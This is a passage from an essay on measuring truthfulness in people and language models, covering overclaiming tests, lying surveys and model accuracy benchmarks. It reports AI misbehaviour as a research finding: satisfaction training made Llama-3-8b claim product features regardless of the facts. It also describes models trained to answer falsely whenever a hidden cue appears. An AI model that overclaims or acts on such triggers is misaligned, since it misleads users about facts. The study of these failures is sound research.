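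Unlike calibration tests, which need questions with known answers, overclaiming tests need only plausible things that don't exist. Anyone who claims to know one must be mistaken or bluffing. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) used a questionnaire of 150 names, events, books, scientific terms and products in ten subjects, with 12 real items and 3 invented ones in each subject. People rated their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well").

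Claiming to know a real item is a hit, and claiming to know an invented one is a false alarm. The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each item produces some feeling of familiarity, stronger on average for real items, and that a person claims to know the item when the feeling passes a certain bar. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas are

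d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ ("d-prime") measures how well the person tells real items from invented ones. The criterion c measures how reluctant the person is to say yes, and a negative value means the person says yes easily.

In the first study, counting any rating above 0 as a claim, students had an overall hit rate of 0.44 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25. These rates give a d′ of 0.52 and a c of 0.41. Now imagine someone with a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.56. Their d′ is also 0.52, so they are no better or worse at telling real from invented, but their c is −0.41. They claim to know more than half of the things that do not exist. (Paulhus and colleagues repeated the calculation at six cut-offs for each student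 and averaged the results. They also reversed the sign of c so that high scores mean more overclaiming.)

A simple count of false alarms would mix overclaiming with real knowledge, because false-alarm rates often rise with hit rates. It would also discard the answers to the 120 real items, which help measure the bar for claiming to know an item. The accuracy and bias scores appear fairly stable. When 44 students retook the test after eight weeks, their accuracy scores correlated 0.76 with the first set, and their bias scores correlated 0.80.

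d′ mostly reflects knowledge, the fact-to-belief link, but c can't be assigned to the belief-to-claim link alone, because a low bar can come from sincere error as well as from bluffing. Paulhus and colleagues think that habitual overclaimers believe their own claims, because they overclaim even when they have nobody to impress. The bar also moves with the context, since a warning about invented items raised it and a request to make a good impression lowered it.

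The same formulas apply to any speaker with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. For Llama-3-8b in the shopping experiment, the rates before the satisfaction training (87.5% and 11.8%) give a d′ of 2.34 and a c of 0.02, and those after it (97.8% and 67.9%) give a d′ of 1.55 and a c of −1.24. So the training cut the model's discrimination by about a third and greatly lowered its threshold for making a claim. Liang and colleagues also found that claims became more frequent, especially where the model's own belief was low. The training raised the Bullshit Index by 0.285, and part of that rise may reflect the lower threshold rather than a weaker link between belief and claim.

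A speaker who never claims an invented item has a false-alarm rate of 0, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the rate before they can compute d′. Three invented items per subject are also too few for a profile, because at any one cut-off the false-alarm rate in a subject can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1. A published list of invented items may be in a language model's training text, so testers need to invent new ones. Familiarity with a term is also only one kind of claim, and someone who never pretends to have read a book may still invent a statistic.

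### Counterfactual tests

The most direct test of truth-sensitivity is a counterfactual test, in which researchers change a fact or the evidence for it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the claim changes. Liang and colleagues did this with the three versions of the product table in the shopping experiment. Before the satisfaction training, Llama-3-8b made these claims, in percentages of each row:

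| Product table | Claimed present | Uncertain | Claimed absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| No information | 20.9 | 62.3 | 16.8 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 26.3 | 61.9 |

To summarize the table, they used Cramér's V, a measure of association between two sets of categories:

V = √(χ² / (N × (k − 1)))

N is the number of cases, and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. χ² (chi-squared) compares the observed count in each cell with the count we would expect if claims were unrelated to the product table. For each cell, we square the difference between the two counts and divide by the expected count, then we add up the results for all cells. In 40.1% of all cases, Llama-3-8b claimed that the feature was present. If its claims had been unrelated to the product table, that share would have been about the same in every row, but it ranged from 11.8%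 to 87.5%.

V is 0 when the claims have no association with the facts and 1 when the facts fully determine the claims. It fell by about half, from 0.575 before the satisfaction training to 0.269 afterwards. On the same data, d′ fell by a third, and the difference between the rates of true and false positive claims fell by three fifths. All three measures show a loss, but "the model lost half its truth-sensitivity" would be true only of V.

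Cramér's V ignores direction, just as the Bullshit Index does. A speaker who swapped "present" and "absent" every time and reported uncertainty correctly would score 1. V also ignores the order of the categories, so it doesn't treat an outright falsehood as worse than an unnecessary "I'm not sure". Readers therefore need the full table as well as the coefficient. Even the table can't show why a claim stays the same when the fact changes. The model may have misread the product data, or it may have read them correctly and ignored them.

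Changing the fact behind a statement has an advantage over a correlation across many statements, because each statement serves as its own comparison. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares probe scores with a model's willingness to defend 120 statements under challenge, and raises the worry that some statements are more plausible than others. Plausibility could raise both the probe score and the strength of the defence, producing a correlation even if neither affects the other. Comparing each statement with itself removes that explanation.

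A tester cannot change many facts, such as the boiling point of ethanol at normal pressure, but can give the model a laboratory report that puts it at 60 °C and see whether the model's claims change. A speaker who believes every document would pass this test, so it also needs to include poor evidence. The speaker's claims should change only in response to good evidence.

Claims should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Asad and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant cue, such as an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. They gave each model 200 questions with the cue and 200 without it. A test that varied only the facts could miss this fault if none of its questions contained the cue.

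### Pooled scores and rankings

Pooling results across domains can also make a speaker look truth-sensitive when they are not sensitive within any domain. Suppose a speaker affirms all of 100 statements about chemistry, of which 90 are true, and denies all of 100 celebrity rumours, of which 10 are true. Within each subject, the speaker gives the same answer whether a statement is true or false. Pooled, the speaker affirms 90 of the 100 true statements and 10 of the 100 false ones, for a high d′ of 2.56. The speaker has noticed only that chemistry statements are usually true and rumours usually false. Scoring each domain separately would reveal this. The same applies to contexts, as the medical and sales settings showed.

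How finely to divide the results is a matter of judgement. Each division leaves fewer questions per score, which makes each score less certain, and it gains little if the scores rise and fall together. Paulhus and colleagues found in a small preliminary sample that people who overclaimed in one subject tended to overclaim in the others. Each language model has to be checked separately to see whether its scores also rise and fall together.

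Two profiles may have no overall order, because one speaker is clearly ahead of another only if it does at least as well in every domain and context and better in at least one. Suppose assistant A has Bullshit Index scores of 0.04 in medicine and 0.42 in sales, and assistant B scores 0.20 in both. If half of the questions come from each setting, B has the better average, 0.20 against 0.23. If nine in ten are medical, A's average falls to about 0.08, well ahead of B's. A has the better average when more than about 58% of the questions are medical, so a hospital and a shop could correctly rank the two assistants in opposite orders.

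The same difficulty arises between the two links. One model can know more than another but report what it knows less faithfully, which Ren and colleagues found to be common among larger models. To add a knowledge score to a score for faithful reporting, we would have to decide how much of one makes up for a loss of the other, and that depends on how the model is used. A researcher who checks every claim may prefer the more knowledgeable model, while a user who can't check any may prefer the more faithful one.

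### Ability and willingness

A speaker who gives a false answer may not know the true one or may be unwilling to give it. Accuracy tests usually count every error as a lack of ability, which is reasonable only if the speaker is trying to answer correctly. Tests of honesty have the opposite problem, because a false answer is dishonest only if it contradicts what the speaker believes.

The benchmark by Ren and colleagues does not count a case as a lie if the model has no consistent belief or avoids the question under pressure. This rule is sensible, but it allows a model to improve its honesty score, one minus the share of lies, by knowing less. Some of the negative correlation between training computation and honesty may arise because larger models have more beliefs to contradict.

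A model can also improve this score by evading questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, lied in 26.6% of cases, which gives it an honesty score of 73.4%. But none of the models shown was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cases must have been evasions, refusals or questions on which it had no consistent belief. Whether those cases should count in the model's favor depends on what the user needs. A refusal doesn't mislead a patient who asks about a dose, but the patient still lacks the answer.

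Researchers can separate ability from willingness in part by changing the incentive and keeping the question the same. A model that answers correctly when asked neutrally but falsely under pressure had the ability to answer correctly. The pressure must not include anything that looks like evidence. Ren and colleagues therefore exclude prompts that announce new findings, because such prompts could change the model's belief as well as its answer. A counterfactual test does the reverse, changing the evidence and keeping the incentive the same. Using both tests on the same questions would show whether a claim responds to the facts and whether it also responds to the reward for saying something else.

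This method cannot detect unwillingness that never varies. If a speaker withholds the truth in the neutral condition as well as under pressure, the researcher will record this as a lack of knowledge. Probing a language model might detect knowledge that its answers don't reveal, but finding a probe that separates true statements from false ones does not show that the model uses that information when it answers.

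## How much do people care about truth when they speak?

Most people report telling few lies, but someone who rarely lies may still claim knowledge they lack, offer opinions without evidence, or pass on headlines without considering whether they are true. Researchers have studied these habits separately, by counting lies, asking people about things that do not exist, changing the audience, and paying for correct answers. Some of these methods test how closely people's beliefs follow the facts, and others test how closely their claims follow their beliefs. Many rely on people's own accounts of how they speak.

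### How lies are spread over people and days

In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in a 24-hour period. Sixty percent reported none, and 5% told almost half of all the lies. If we round that to half, those 50 people told about seven times as many lies per head as the other 350 who lied. The average of one or two lies a day that researchers often quote is therefore a poor guide to how much a typical person lies.

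Serota and Levine (2014) surveyed 2,980 people in the United Kingdom, asking separately about little white lies and big important ones. White lies were more common, and the survey again supported a distinction between everyday liars and a few prolific ones. According to The Psychologist, 24.4% of the British sample said they told no lies on a typical day, compared with 59.9% of the American sample. Asking about white lies by name may have reminded British respondents of lies they would otherwise have left out, so the difference doesn't show that the British lie more. *A Few Prolific Liars* also lists a study from South Korea and a replication in Japan.

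A one-day survey cannot distinguish a habitual liar from a usually honest person who lied a lot that day. A later study followed 632 university students for 91 days and collected reports of 116,366 lies, or about two per person per day. About three quarters of the students lied rarely. Stable differences between people accounted for about 58% of the variation in lying, and day-to-day changes in the same person accounted for the other 42%. Markowitz (2022), summarizing this work, writes that some people had "bad lie days". Around 90% of the lies were white lies.

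The 42% is good evidence that a person's truthfulness varies with the situation, but it doesn't explain why people lied more on some days than others. Some of it may reflect how much they talked, since a day of meetings offers more opportunities to lie than a day alone.

All these figures come from people's reports of their own lying. Serota and Levine point out that self-reports usually correlate well with more objective measures. This means that people who admit to more lies tend to lie more, but the totals could still be wrong. If everyone reported exactly half of their lies, the correlation would still be perfect.

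Lie counts also depend on how researchers define a lie. Some earlier studies counted exaggerations and evasions as well as outright falsehoods. Under the narrower definition, which counts only outright falsehoods, a lie is a failure of the belief-to-claim link, so a speaker who makes a claim with no idea whether it is true has not lied and would not report a lie.

### Pressure to have an opinion

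Frankfurt suggested that people bullshit when they have to talk about things they don't know about. *Antecedents of Bullshitting* (2018), by the psychologist John Petrocelli, reports two experiments that test this suggestion. Jarrett (2018) describes them in *The results are in from the first study*.

In the first, nearly 600 people on a survey website read that a man named Jim had pulled out of a race for a seat on the city council. Petrocelli then invited them to list five possible reasons. He gave half the participants 13 facts about Jim beforehand, such as that Jim liked to be admired. He told half that they didn't have to list any reasons, and half that judges who knew Jim extremely well would score their answers. Participants then rated how much they had been concerned with evidence and established knowledge when they wrote their reasons. Petrocelli treated low concern as bullshitting,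 although his instructions never used the word.

Participants admitted to more bullshitting when they had no background information, when they felt obliged to answer, and when their readers knew little about Jim. Feeling obliged to answer had a stronger effect than how much the readers knew. Uninformed participants bullshitted a lot when they felt obliged to answer, even when they knew that their readers were better informed.

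The effect of background information is not surprising, since someone who knows nothing about Jim has no evidence to be concerned with. The effect of obligation is more informative because random assignment gave people who were free to stay silent the same evidence, on average, as those who were obliged to speak. The difference therefore arose in how people turned their beliefs into claims. This may be partly because people who could leave reasons out listed only those they thought well founded, but that would still make what they said more sensitive to truth.

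In the second experiment, participants justified their attitudes to affirmative action, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some knew nothing about who would read their answers. The others expected the reader to be a sociology professor with expertise on these issues, who agreed with them, disagreed with them, or had not revealed his position. Participants admitted to the least bullshitting when they expected an expert who disagreed. Those who expected an expert who agreed admitted to some of the most, as did those who knew nothing about their readers. The reader's expertise was not enough to make people careful, and they seem to have needed some prospect of being challenged.

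Petrocelli did not compare anyone's reasons with the facts. Jarrett notes that the research had no objective marker of bullshitting, and that giving inconsequential opinions on a survey website is very different from ordinary conversation. Expecting a critical reader might also change how people rate their own answers, for example by making them want to see those answers as well supported. A more direct test would give different participants different facts about Jim and measure how closely their reasons followed those facts, with and without the obligation to answer.

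### Persuasive and evasive bullshitting

Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2020), in *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale*, developed a questionnaire in which people rate how often they bullshit in each of 12 situations, from "never" to "a lot / all the time". Eight items concern persuasive bullshitting, which means exaggerating to impress people, win them over or fit in. The other four concern evasive bullshitting, which means avoiding a direct answer that could cause trouble or hurt, as in the item "When a direct answer might get me in trouble" (quoted from PsyToolkit).

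Carson's politician, who avoids a question about abortion without saying anything false, is an evasive bullshitter. A test that compares claims with beliefs would not detect her evasion.

Littrell and colleagues tested the scale on samples of 361, 317 and 300 people from the United States and Canada. In the second sample, bullshitting scores correlated 0.65 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lying. Still, statistical models that treated bullshitting and lying as separate habits fitted the answers better than a model that merged them. Finding lying acceptable also correlated more strongly with lying scores (0.54) than with bullshitting scores (0.40).

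Participants in the third sample did two tasks that tested whether the two kinds of bullshitting predict different behavior. They said which terms they knew from a list of 18 political terms, 6 of them invented. They also read four awkward social situations and rated how likely they would be to tell the truth, lie or evade the question. The table shows how each kind of bullshitting correlates with these responses when the other kind is held constant.

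| Response | Persuasive | Evasive |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming on political terms | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| Would tell the truth | 0.15 | −0.17 |
| Would evade | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Would lie | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The signs of the correlations support the distinction between the two kinds, but even the largest correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

In this study, Littrell and colleagues calculated the overclaiming score by subtracting the share of real terms a person claimed to know from the share of invented terms they claimed to know. Someone who claimed to know all 18 terms would score zero, and so would someone who claimed to know none. The score therefore reflects how badly a person tells real terms from invented ones more than how readily they claim knowledge. Persuasive bullshitters also scored lower on tests of vocabulary and numeracy, so some of the 0.26 correlation may reflect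 ignorance rather than boasting. Better evidence of a readiness to overclaim comes from the first sample, where a plain count of claims to know invented items also correlated 0.26 with overall bullshitting scores.

People may bullshit when they answer the scale's questions. Littrell and colleagues reply that self-reports of dishonesty agree reasonably well with reports by others and with actual cheating. But people can only report what they notice, so someone who repeats doubtful claims without ever thinking about the evidence may sincerely answer "never".

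### Claiming to know what doesn't exist

Overclaiming tests avoid this worry because they do not require people to notice their own bullshitting. The largest such study is Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2019), *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?*, which used data on 40,550 fifteen-year-olds in nine mainly English-speaking countries. The students took part in PISA 2012, an international test of school skills, and its questionnaire asked how familiar they were with 16 mathematical concepts, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well, understand the concept". Three of the concepts, "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction", were invented.

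Boys claimed more familiarity with the invented concepts than girls did, and students from better-off homes claimed more than those from poorer ones. North Americans claimed more than Europeans. Canada ranked just ahead of the United States at the top, with England, Australia and New Zealand in the middle, according to Tes' *Which pupils are the world's biggest 'bullshitters'?*. Students who overclaimed were also more confident about mathematical tasks, such as working out a television's price after a 30% discount, and more likely to say that they persevered and were popular at school. Jerrim and colleagues took account of measured achievement in these comparisons, so greater ability alone does not explain the students' confidence.

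A student who claims to understand declarative fractions may be bluffing or mistaken. Students could easily confuse "proper number" with the real term "proper fraction". The overclaimers' confidence in their own mathematics is consistent with sincere error, but also with a habit of giving flattering answers throughout a questionnaire. *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data* (2023), the peer-reviewed version of the study, uses the more neutral word "overclaiming" in its title. This seems right, because the answers show that students claimed knowledge they didn't have, but not that they were unconcerned about the truth.

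*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) provides better evidence about the cause. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed to know more nonexistent financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. The effect was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew biology overclaimed in biology. In a further study, warning people that some of the concepts were fictitious did not weaken the relationship between self-perceived knowledge and overclaiming. If people had been overclaiming to look good, we would expect the warning to weaken that relationship, because the warning raised the risk of being caught. Leading people to think they knew a lot about geography also made them claim familiarity with places that do not exist.

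These results suggest that much overclaiming comes from a fault in the fact-to-belief link. The speaker reasons, perhaps without noticing, that they know about finance and so must have come across this term. In that case the speaker is sincere but mistaken about what they know, so a general appeal to honesty would do little to correct the claim.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* that true experts overclaim less, while people who see themselves as experts overclaim more. True expertise also protects more strongly against overclaiming in people who rate their own expertise highly. The riskiest speaker on a subject is therefore someone who wrongly believes they are an expert. Such a person can be hard for listeners to recognize, because a real expert may sound equally sure. According to the journal's newsletter, *New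 article in OBHDP (March 19th, 2025)*, the same researchers propose in newer work that overclaiming also depends on the information surrounding the question.

### Judging a headline and sharing it

People can also fail to use knowledge they have. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) compared how people judge news headlines with what they say they would share on social media. Whether a headline was true strongly affected whether people judged it accurate, but had little effect on whether they said they would share it.

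Pennycook and colleagues think it is uncommon for people to knowingly spread falsehoods. They attribute only about 16% of the sharing of false headlines to people who knew the headlines were false. The rest came from people who mistook the headline for a true one or didn't think about its accuracy when sharing it. Drawing people's attention to accuracy improved the quality of what they shared.

The fact-to-belief link held fairly well when someone asked about accuracy, but the resulting beliefs had little influence on sharing. Asking about accuracy changes the situation being measured, since many of these people may have formed no view of a headline's accuracy until a researcher asked for one. The results therefore don't show that most of them shared headlines against their own beliefs.

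Sharing also differs from asserting. People share headlines to mock them, to ask what friends make of them, or because they are funny. Saying in a survey that they would share a headline is even further from asserting it, because nobody sees the post and their reputation isn't at risk. The study therefore shows that people can neglect accuracy when they pass information on, but we can't infer from it how careful they are when they assert something themselves.

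### Partisan answers to factual questions

When pollsters ask Americans factual questions about politics, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president, Democrats and Republicans often give different answers that favor their own party. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the two groups really believe different things. In two experiments, participants were offered small payments for correct answers and for answering "don't know". The payments sharply reduced the gap between the two groups' answers, and the paper concludes that the apparent difference in beliefs may be "more illusory than real".

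Payment can remove two kinds of partisan answer. Some people know the correct answer but give another to support their party, which political scientists call cheerleading. Others don't know and guess in their party's favor. Cheerleaders, much like liars, say something they don't believe, whereas guessers resemble the shop assistant who had no information about 5G and said yes.

The two payments separate these groups. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the researchers pay $1 for the correct one and 60 cents for "don't know". A cheerleader who is 90% sure of the truth expects 90 cents from an honest answer and only 10 cents from her party's answer, so cheerleading costs her 80 cents. Someone who has no idea expects 50 cents from either answer and does better to take the 60 cents. If the researchers paid only for correct answers, that person could keep guessing for the party at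 no cost. So if the gap narrows further when they also pay for "don't know", that suggests some people were guessing. Bullock and colleagues argue from their results that Americans know little about politics but often recognize that they don't know.

Other scholars have treated partisan answers as direct reports of what partisans think. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, grants that they may be right but objects that their arguments don't rule out cheerleading or distinguish beliefs people already held from answers they made up on the spot. An answer made up on the spot may still be sincere. A Republican who knows nothing about unemployment under a Republican president, but thinks Republicans manage the economy well, has some reason to guess that unemployment fell.

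The survey may also produce some of the gap. Questions that encourage people to guess allow more partisan guesses, and mentioning a party leads more people to choose the answer that favors their side. The gap in an ordinary survey is therefore a poor estimate of how far the two parties' beliefs differ.

The effect of payment is ambiguous. It may make people search their memories harder, which would change the belief as well as the claim. It may also lead people to give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, even if they don't believe it. Partisans who trust neither official statistics nor the researchers would then look more truthful when paid without being more sincere. Still, the results are hard to explain if everyone was already reporting a settled belief as carefully as they could.

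### The human profile

These studies provide more evidence about contexts than about domains. The table lists the conditions this evidence covers and the link that each condition most plausibly affects.

| Condition | Effect on what people say | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to give an opinion | Less concern for evidence | Belief to claim |
| Expert reader who disagrees | More concern for evidence | Belief to claim |
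| Direct answer would cause trouble or hurt | More evasion, by people's own account | Belief to claim |
| Attention drawn to accuracy | Better choice of headlines to share | Belief to claim |
| Payment for correct answers and "don't know" | Smaller gap between parties | Mainly belief to claim |
| Feeling expert in the subject | More claims to know invented things | Fact to belief |
| Real expertise in the subject | Fewer claims to know invented things | Fact to belief |

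Paying people a few cents or asking them about accuracy teaches them nothing new about politics or the news, yet it brings what they say or share closer to the facts. Much human carelessness about truth therefore seems to come from people not using what they know, which supports the idea that what they ordinarily say and share understates how careful they could be. Self-perceived expertise is harder to deal with, because someone who sincerely believes they know a term has no better answer to give when offered an incentive.

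These studies found a clear motive for giving wrong answers only in politics, where the motive was party loyalty. In mathematics, finance and biology, they found that people misjudge what they know, to a degree that depends on their real and imagined expertise. These findings are not enough to rank subjects by how much people care about the truth, because the headline studies, the partisan questions and the lists of invented terms use different tasks and scores. A larger effect in one of them doesn't mean that people are less truthful about that subject.

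The evidence is also largely American and mostly comes from surveys in which a false answer harms nobody. A pharmacist who claims on a survey to know a nonexistent drug well might still check carefully before filling a prescription for it. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people across several subjects and vary the stakes in each, which none of these studies did.

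## On which subjects do language models track the facts well or badly?

Researchers can compare accuracy across subjects more easily in models than in people, because they can ask the same model thousands of questions in the same form. When nobody gives the model a reason to answer falsely, a wrong answer usually means its internal estimate was wrong or it guessed when it should have said it didn't know.

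### Exact questions in six domains

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 questions about 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has a short, exact answer. For a question on the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. The models had no search tool or reference text, and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

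The score, called the Omniscience Index, is

Index = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Partly correct answers and refusals score zero. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth.

The leading model varied by domain. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models' rankings also varied by domain. Grok 4 Fast, for example, ranked 16th overall but 7th in science, engineering and mathematics.

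We can't tell from the rankings whether models know more law than medicine. Jackson and colleagues used leading models' answers to make sure the questions were hard enough, so a low score in one domain may only mean that the questions kept in that domain were harder. GPT-5 wrote the questions in English, largely from American, British and other English-language sources, so the law results may not apply to Brazilian law, for example. Jackson and colleagues published only a tenth of the questions and warn that this sample is too small for reliable domain scores, so other researchers don't have enough data to repeat the comparison by subject.

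Overall scores have risen quickly since then. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in the original test, at 4.8. Earlier in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, with 33. More recently, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. The table separates models' knowledge from their behavior when they lack it. The sign ≈ marks values calculated from the published ones, assuming that the scoring rule has not changed.

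| Model | Correct | Wrong | Index | Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | ≈22% | ≈−6 | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | ≈31% | 4.8 | ≈49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | ≈39% | ≈0 | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | ≈49% | ≈−10 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | ≈24% | 43 | ≈73% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but had the better index, because it more often declined to answer the ones it couldn't get right. Claude Fable 5.1 has a much higher index because it answered more questions correctly, nearly twice as many as Claude 4.1 Opus. When it didn't answer correctly, though, it was more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline. This may be partly because the questions a newer model still gets wrong are ones where a wrong answer looks especially convincing. Users who ask Claude Fable 5.1 such questions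 will see fewer errors than before, but they shouldn't assume an answer is correct just because the model gave one.

### Facts that change

Some facts, such as who is prime minister and what the benefit rates are, can change after a model's training ends, while boiling points and old court cases stay the same. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and published the first results in October 2026. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and that none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic topics. The errors were mostly about policies and figures that had changed and rules that differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom. Several models presented one nation's rule as if it applied to all four.

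*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber, describes an accuracy test of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, which the government had raised to £9.95 in June 2025. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but some models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others.

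The same chatbot sometimes got the football answer right, so a missing fact can't fully explain its errors. It may have found a different web page that day, or the random choice of words may have changed the answer. The company may also have changed the model, since it can do so without renaming a product such as "Gemini" or "Claude". A user who asks only once can't tell whether they got a right answer or a wrong one. Twenty-two questions are also too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong about particular subjects, such as immigration or sport.

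Language models can get facts wrong even when the correct information is online. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity had written about them. Before a fact check appears, a chatbot may have little information except the false claim. Afterwards, it has to find the correction and give it more weight than the original claim.

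Language models also seem to track facts about elections badly. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the startup Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%. Forum AI also found that the answers that looked most professional, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. The startup graded the answers with its own AI model, so these figures depend on how well that model judges political facts. We also can't compare the 36% with the error rates in the table above, because a long answer has more chances to contain an error than a one-word answer about coal coke.

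The Open Data Institute built more than 22,000 questions and answers about British public services from the government's website and tested 11 models on them. Small models were competitive with large ones. But the institute warns that the quality of answers varied widely, with some far worse than the rest. For someone asking about a government benefit, the chance of getting one of those answers may matter more than the average quality.

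### Eighty percent correct on research hypotheses

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT on a subject where the answers are harder to know. They took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each was true, counting an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding. They asked each question ten times, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini, a small model even then, in mid-2025. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%.

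The 80% is less impressive than it looks. On hypotheses that the research had not supported, GPT-5 mini was right only 16.4% of the time, so it called 83.6% of them true. Cicek and colleagues adjust for chance by comparing the model with a coin toss, which gives an "effective" accuracy of about 60%. But a coin toss is the wrong comparison, because most of the hypotheses were supported. We can work out roughly how many. The model was wrong on 20% of all answers and on 83.6% of those about unsupported hypotheses, so the unsupported ones made up at most

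0.20 / 0.836 ≈ 24%

of the set. A speaker who said "true" every time would therefore have been right at least 76% of the time without knowing anything about marketing.

The same figures limit how much GPT-5 mini's answers could have depended on the findings. Even if it called every supported hypothesis true, it said "true" at most 100 − 83.6 = 16.4 percentage points more often for supported hypotheses than for unsupported ones. This gap is smaller than the 30 points that Llama-3-8b retained after its satisfaction training, although Llama-3-8b was given the product table and GPT-5 mini had to predict research results.

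Cicek and colleagues think the model tends to approve any statement it is given, which would be a form of sycophancy. Another possibility is that the model has learned that most published hypotheses succeed, which would make "true" a good guess when it is uncertain. Researchers could test the two explanations by reversing each hypothesis, so that "advertising raises sales" becomes "advertising lowers sales". A model that tends to approve would call both versions true.

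GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 mini did best on mediation hypotheses, where one thing affects another through a third, and worst on moderation hypotheses, where an effect depends on a condition. Cicek and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT does poorly at conditional reasoning. But a model that nearly always answers "true" will score best on whichever type of hypothesis researchers most often confirm, so the difference may have little to do with reasoning.

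GPT-5 mini's answers were also less erratic than the headline result suggests. It was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%, and its verdict changed between identical prompts on the remaining 13.2%. Repeating a question can reveal that a model is unsure, but it doesn't expose the errors that the model makes every time.

### What is true and what sounds true

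Results are uneven partly because a model can do well on many subjects without following the truth. A model that learned to affirm whatever sounds true would be right wherever the truth is unsurprising and wrong about common misconceptions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) presents a test of whether a model affirms what is true or only what sounds true.

Wen and colleagues used models whose developers had released checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points during pre-training. Each prompt began with obviously true or false claims and their labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labeled false. The rules "affirm what is true" and "affirm what sounds true" both fit these examples. The model then had to label a claim on which the two rules disagree, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which sounds false but is true.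 They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two labels, so a badly phrased answer couldn't affect the result.

The models kept switching between the two rules from one checkpoint to another during training. If they had gradually learned to follow the truth, their scores would have risen steadily. Wen and colleagues call this switching mode-hopping, and they found it in other tests with the same design. In one, the example answers to some simple sums ran 1, 2, 3, and the next question was 68 − 60. A model that copies the pattern answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. The larger of the two main models, OLMo3-32B, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

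Ordinary noise doesn't explain these swings. The models' scores on ten common datasets stayed steady over the same period, and one more training step hardly changed the answers. Wen and colleagues suggest that deep and shallow ways of processing text compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the model uses. This is a conjecture, but it fits their finding that larger models swing less on the easier tasks.

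A model that fails the Mercury question may have learned the fact but still follow the shallow rule, because the examples fit either approach. A direct question to an assistant about Mercury doesn't have this ambiguity. Still, a model's state at a given checkpoint can have lasting effects. Wen and colleagues gave the same further training in mathematics to two checkpoints of one model, one that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly. The first then scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%.

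Mode-hopping also varied by dataset. A checkpoint that followed the deeper rule on one dataset often followed the shallow rule on another, although the larger models were more consistent across datasets. Good results in one domain are therefore weak evidence about results in another, and a test of unsurprising facts can't show which rule a model is following.

### When training favors the true version

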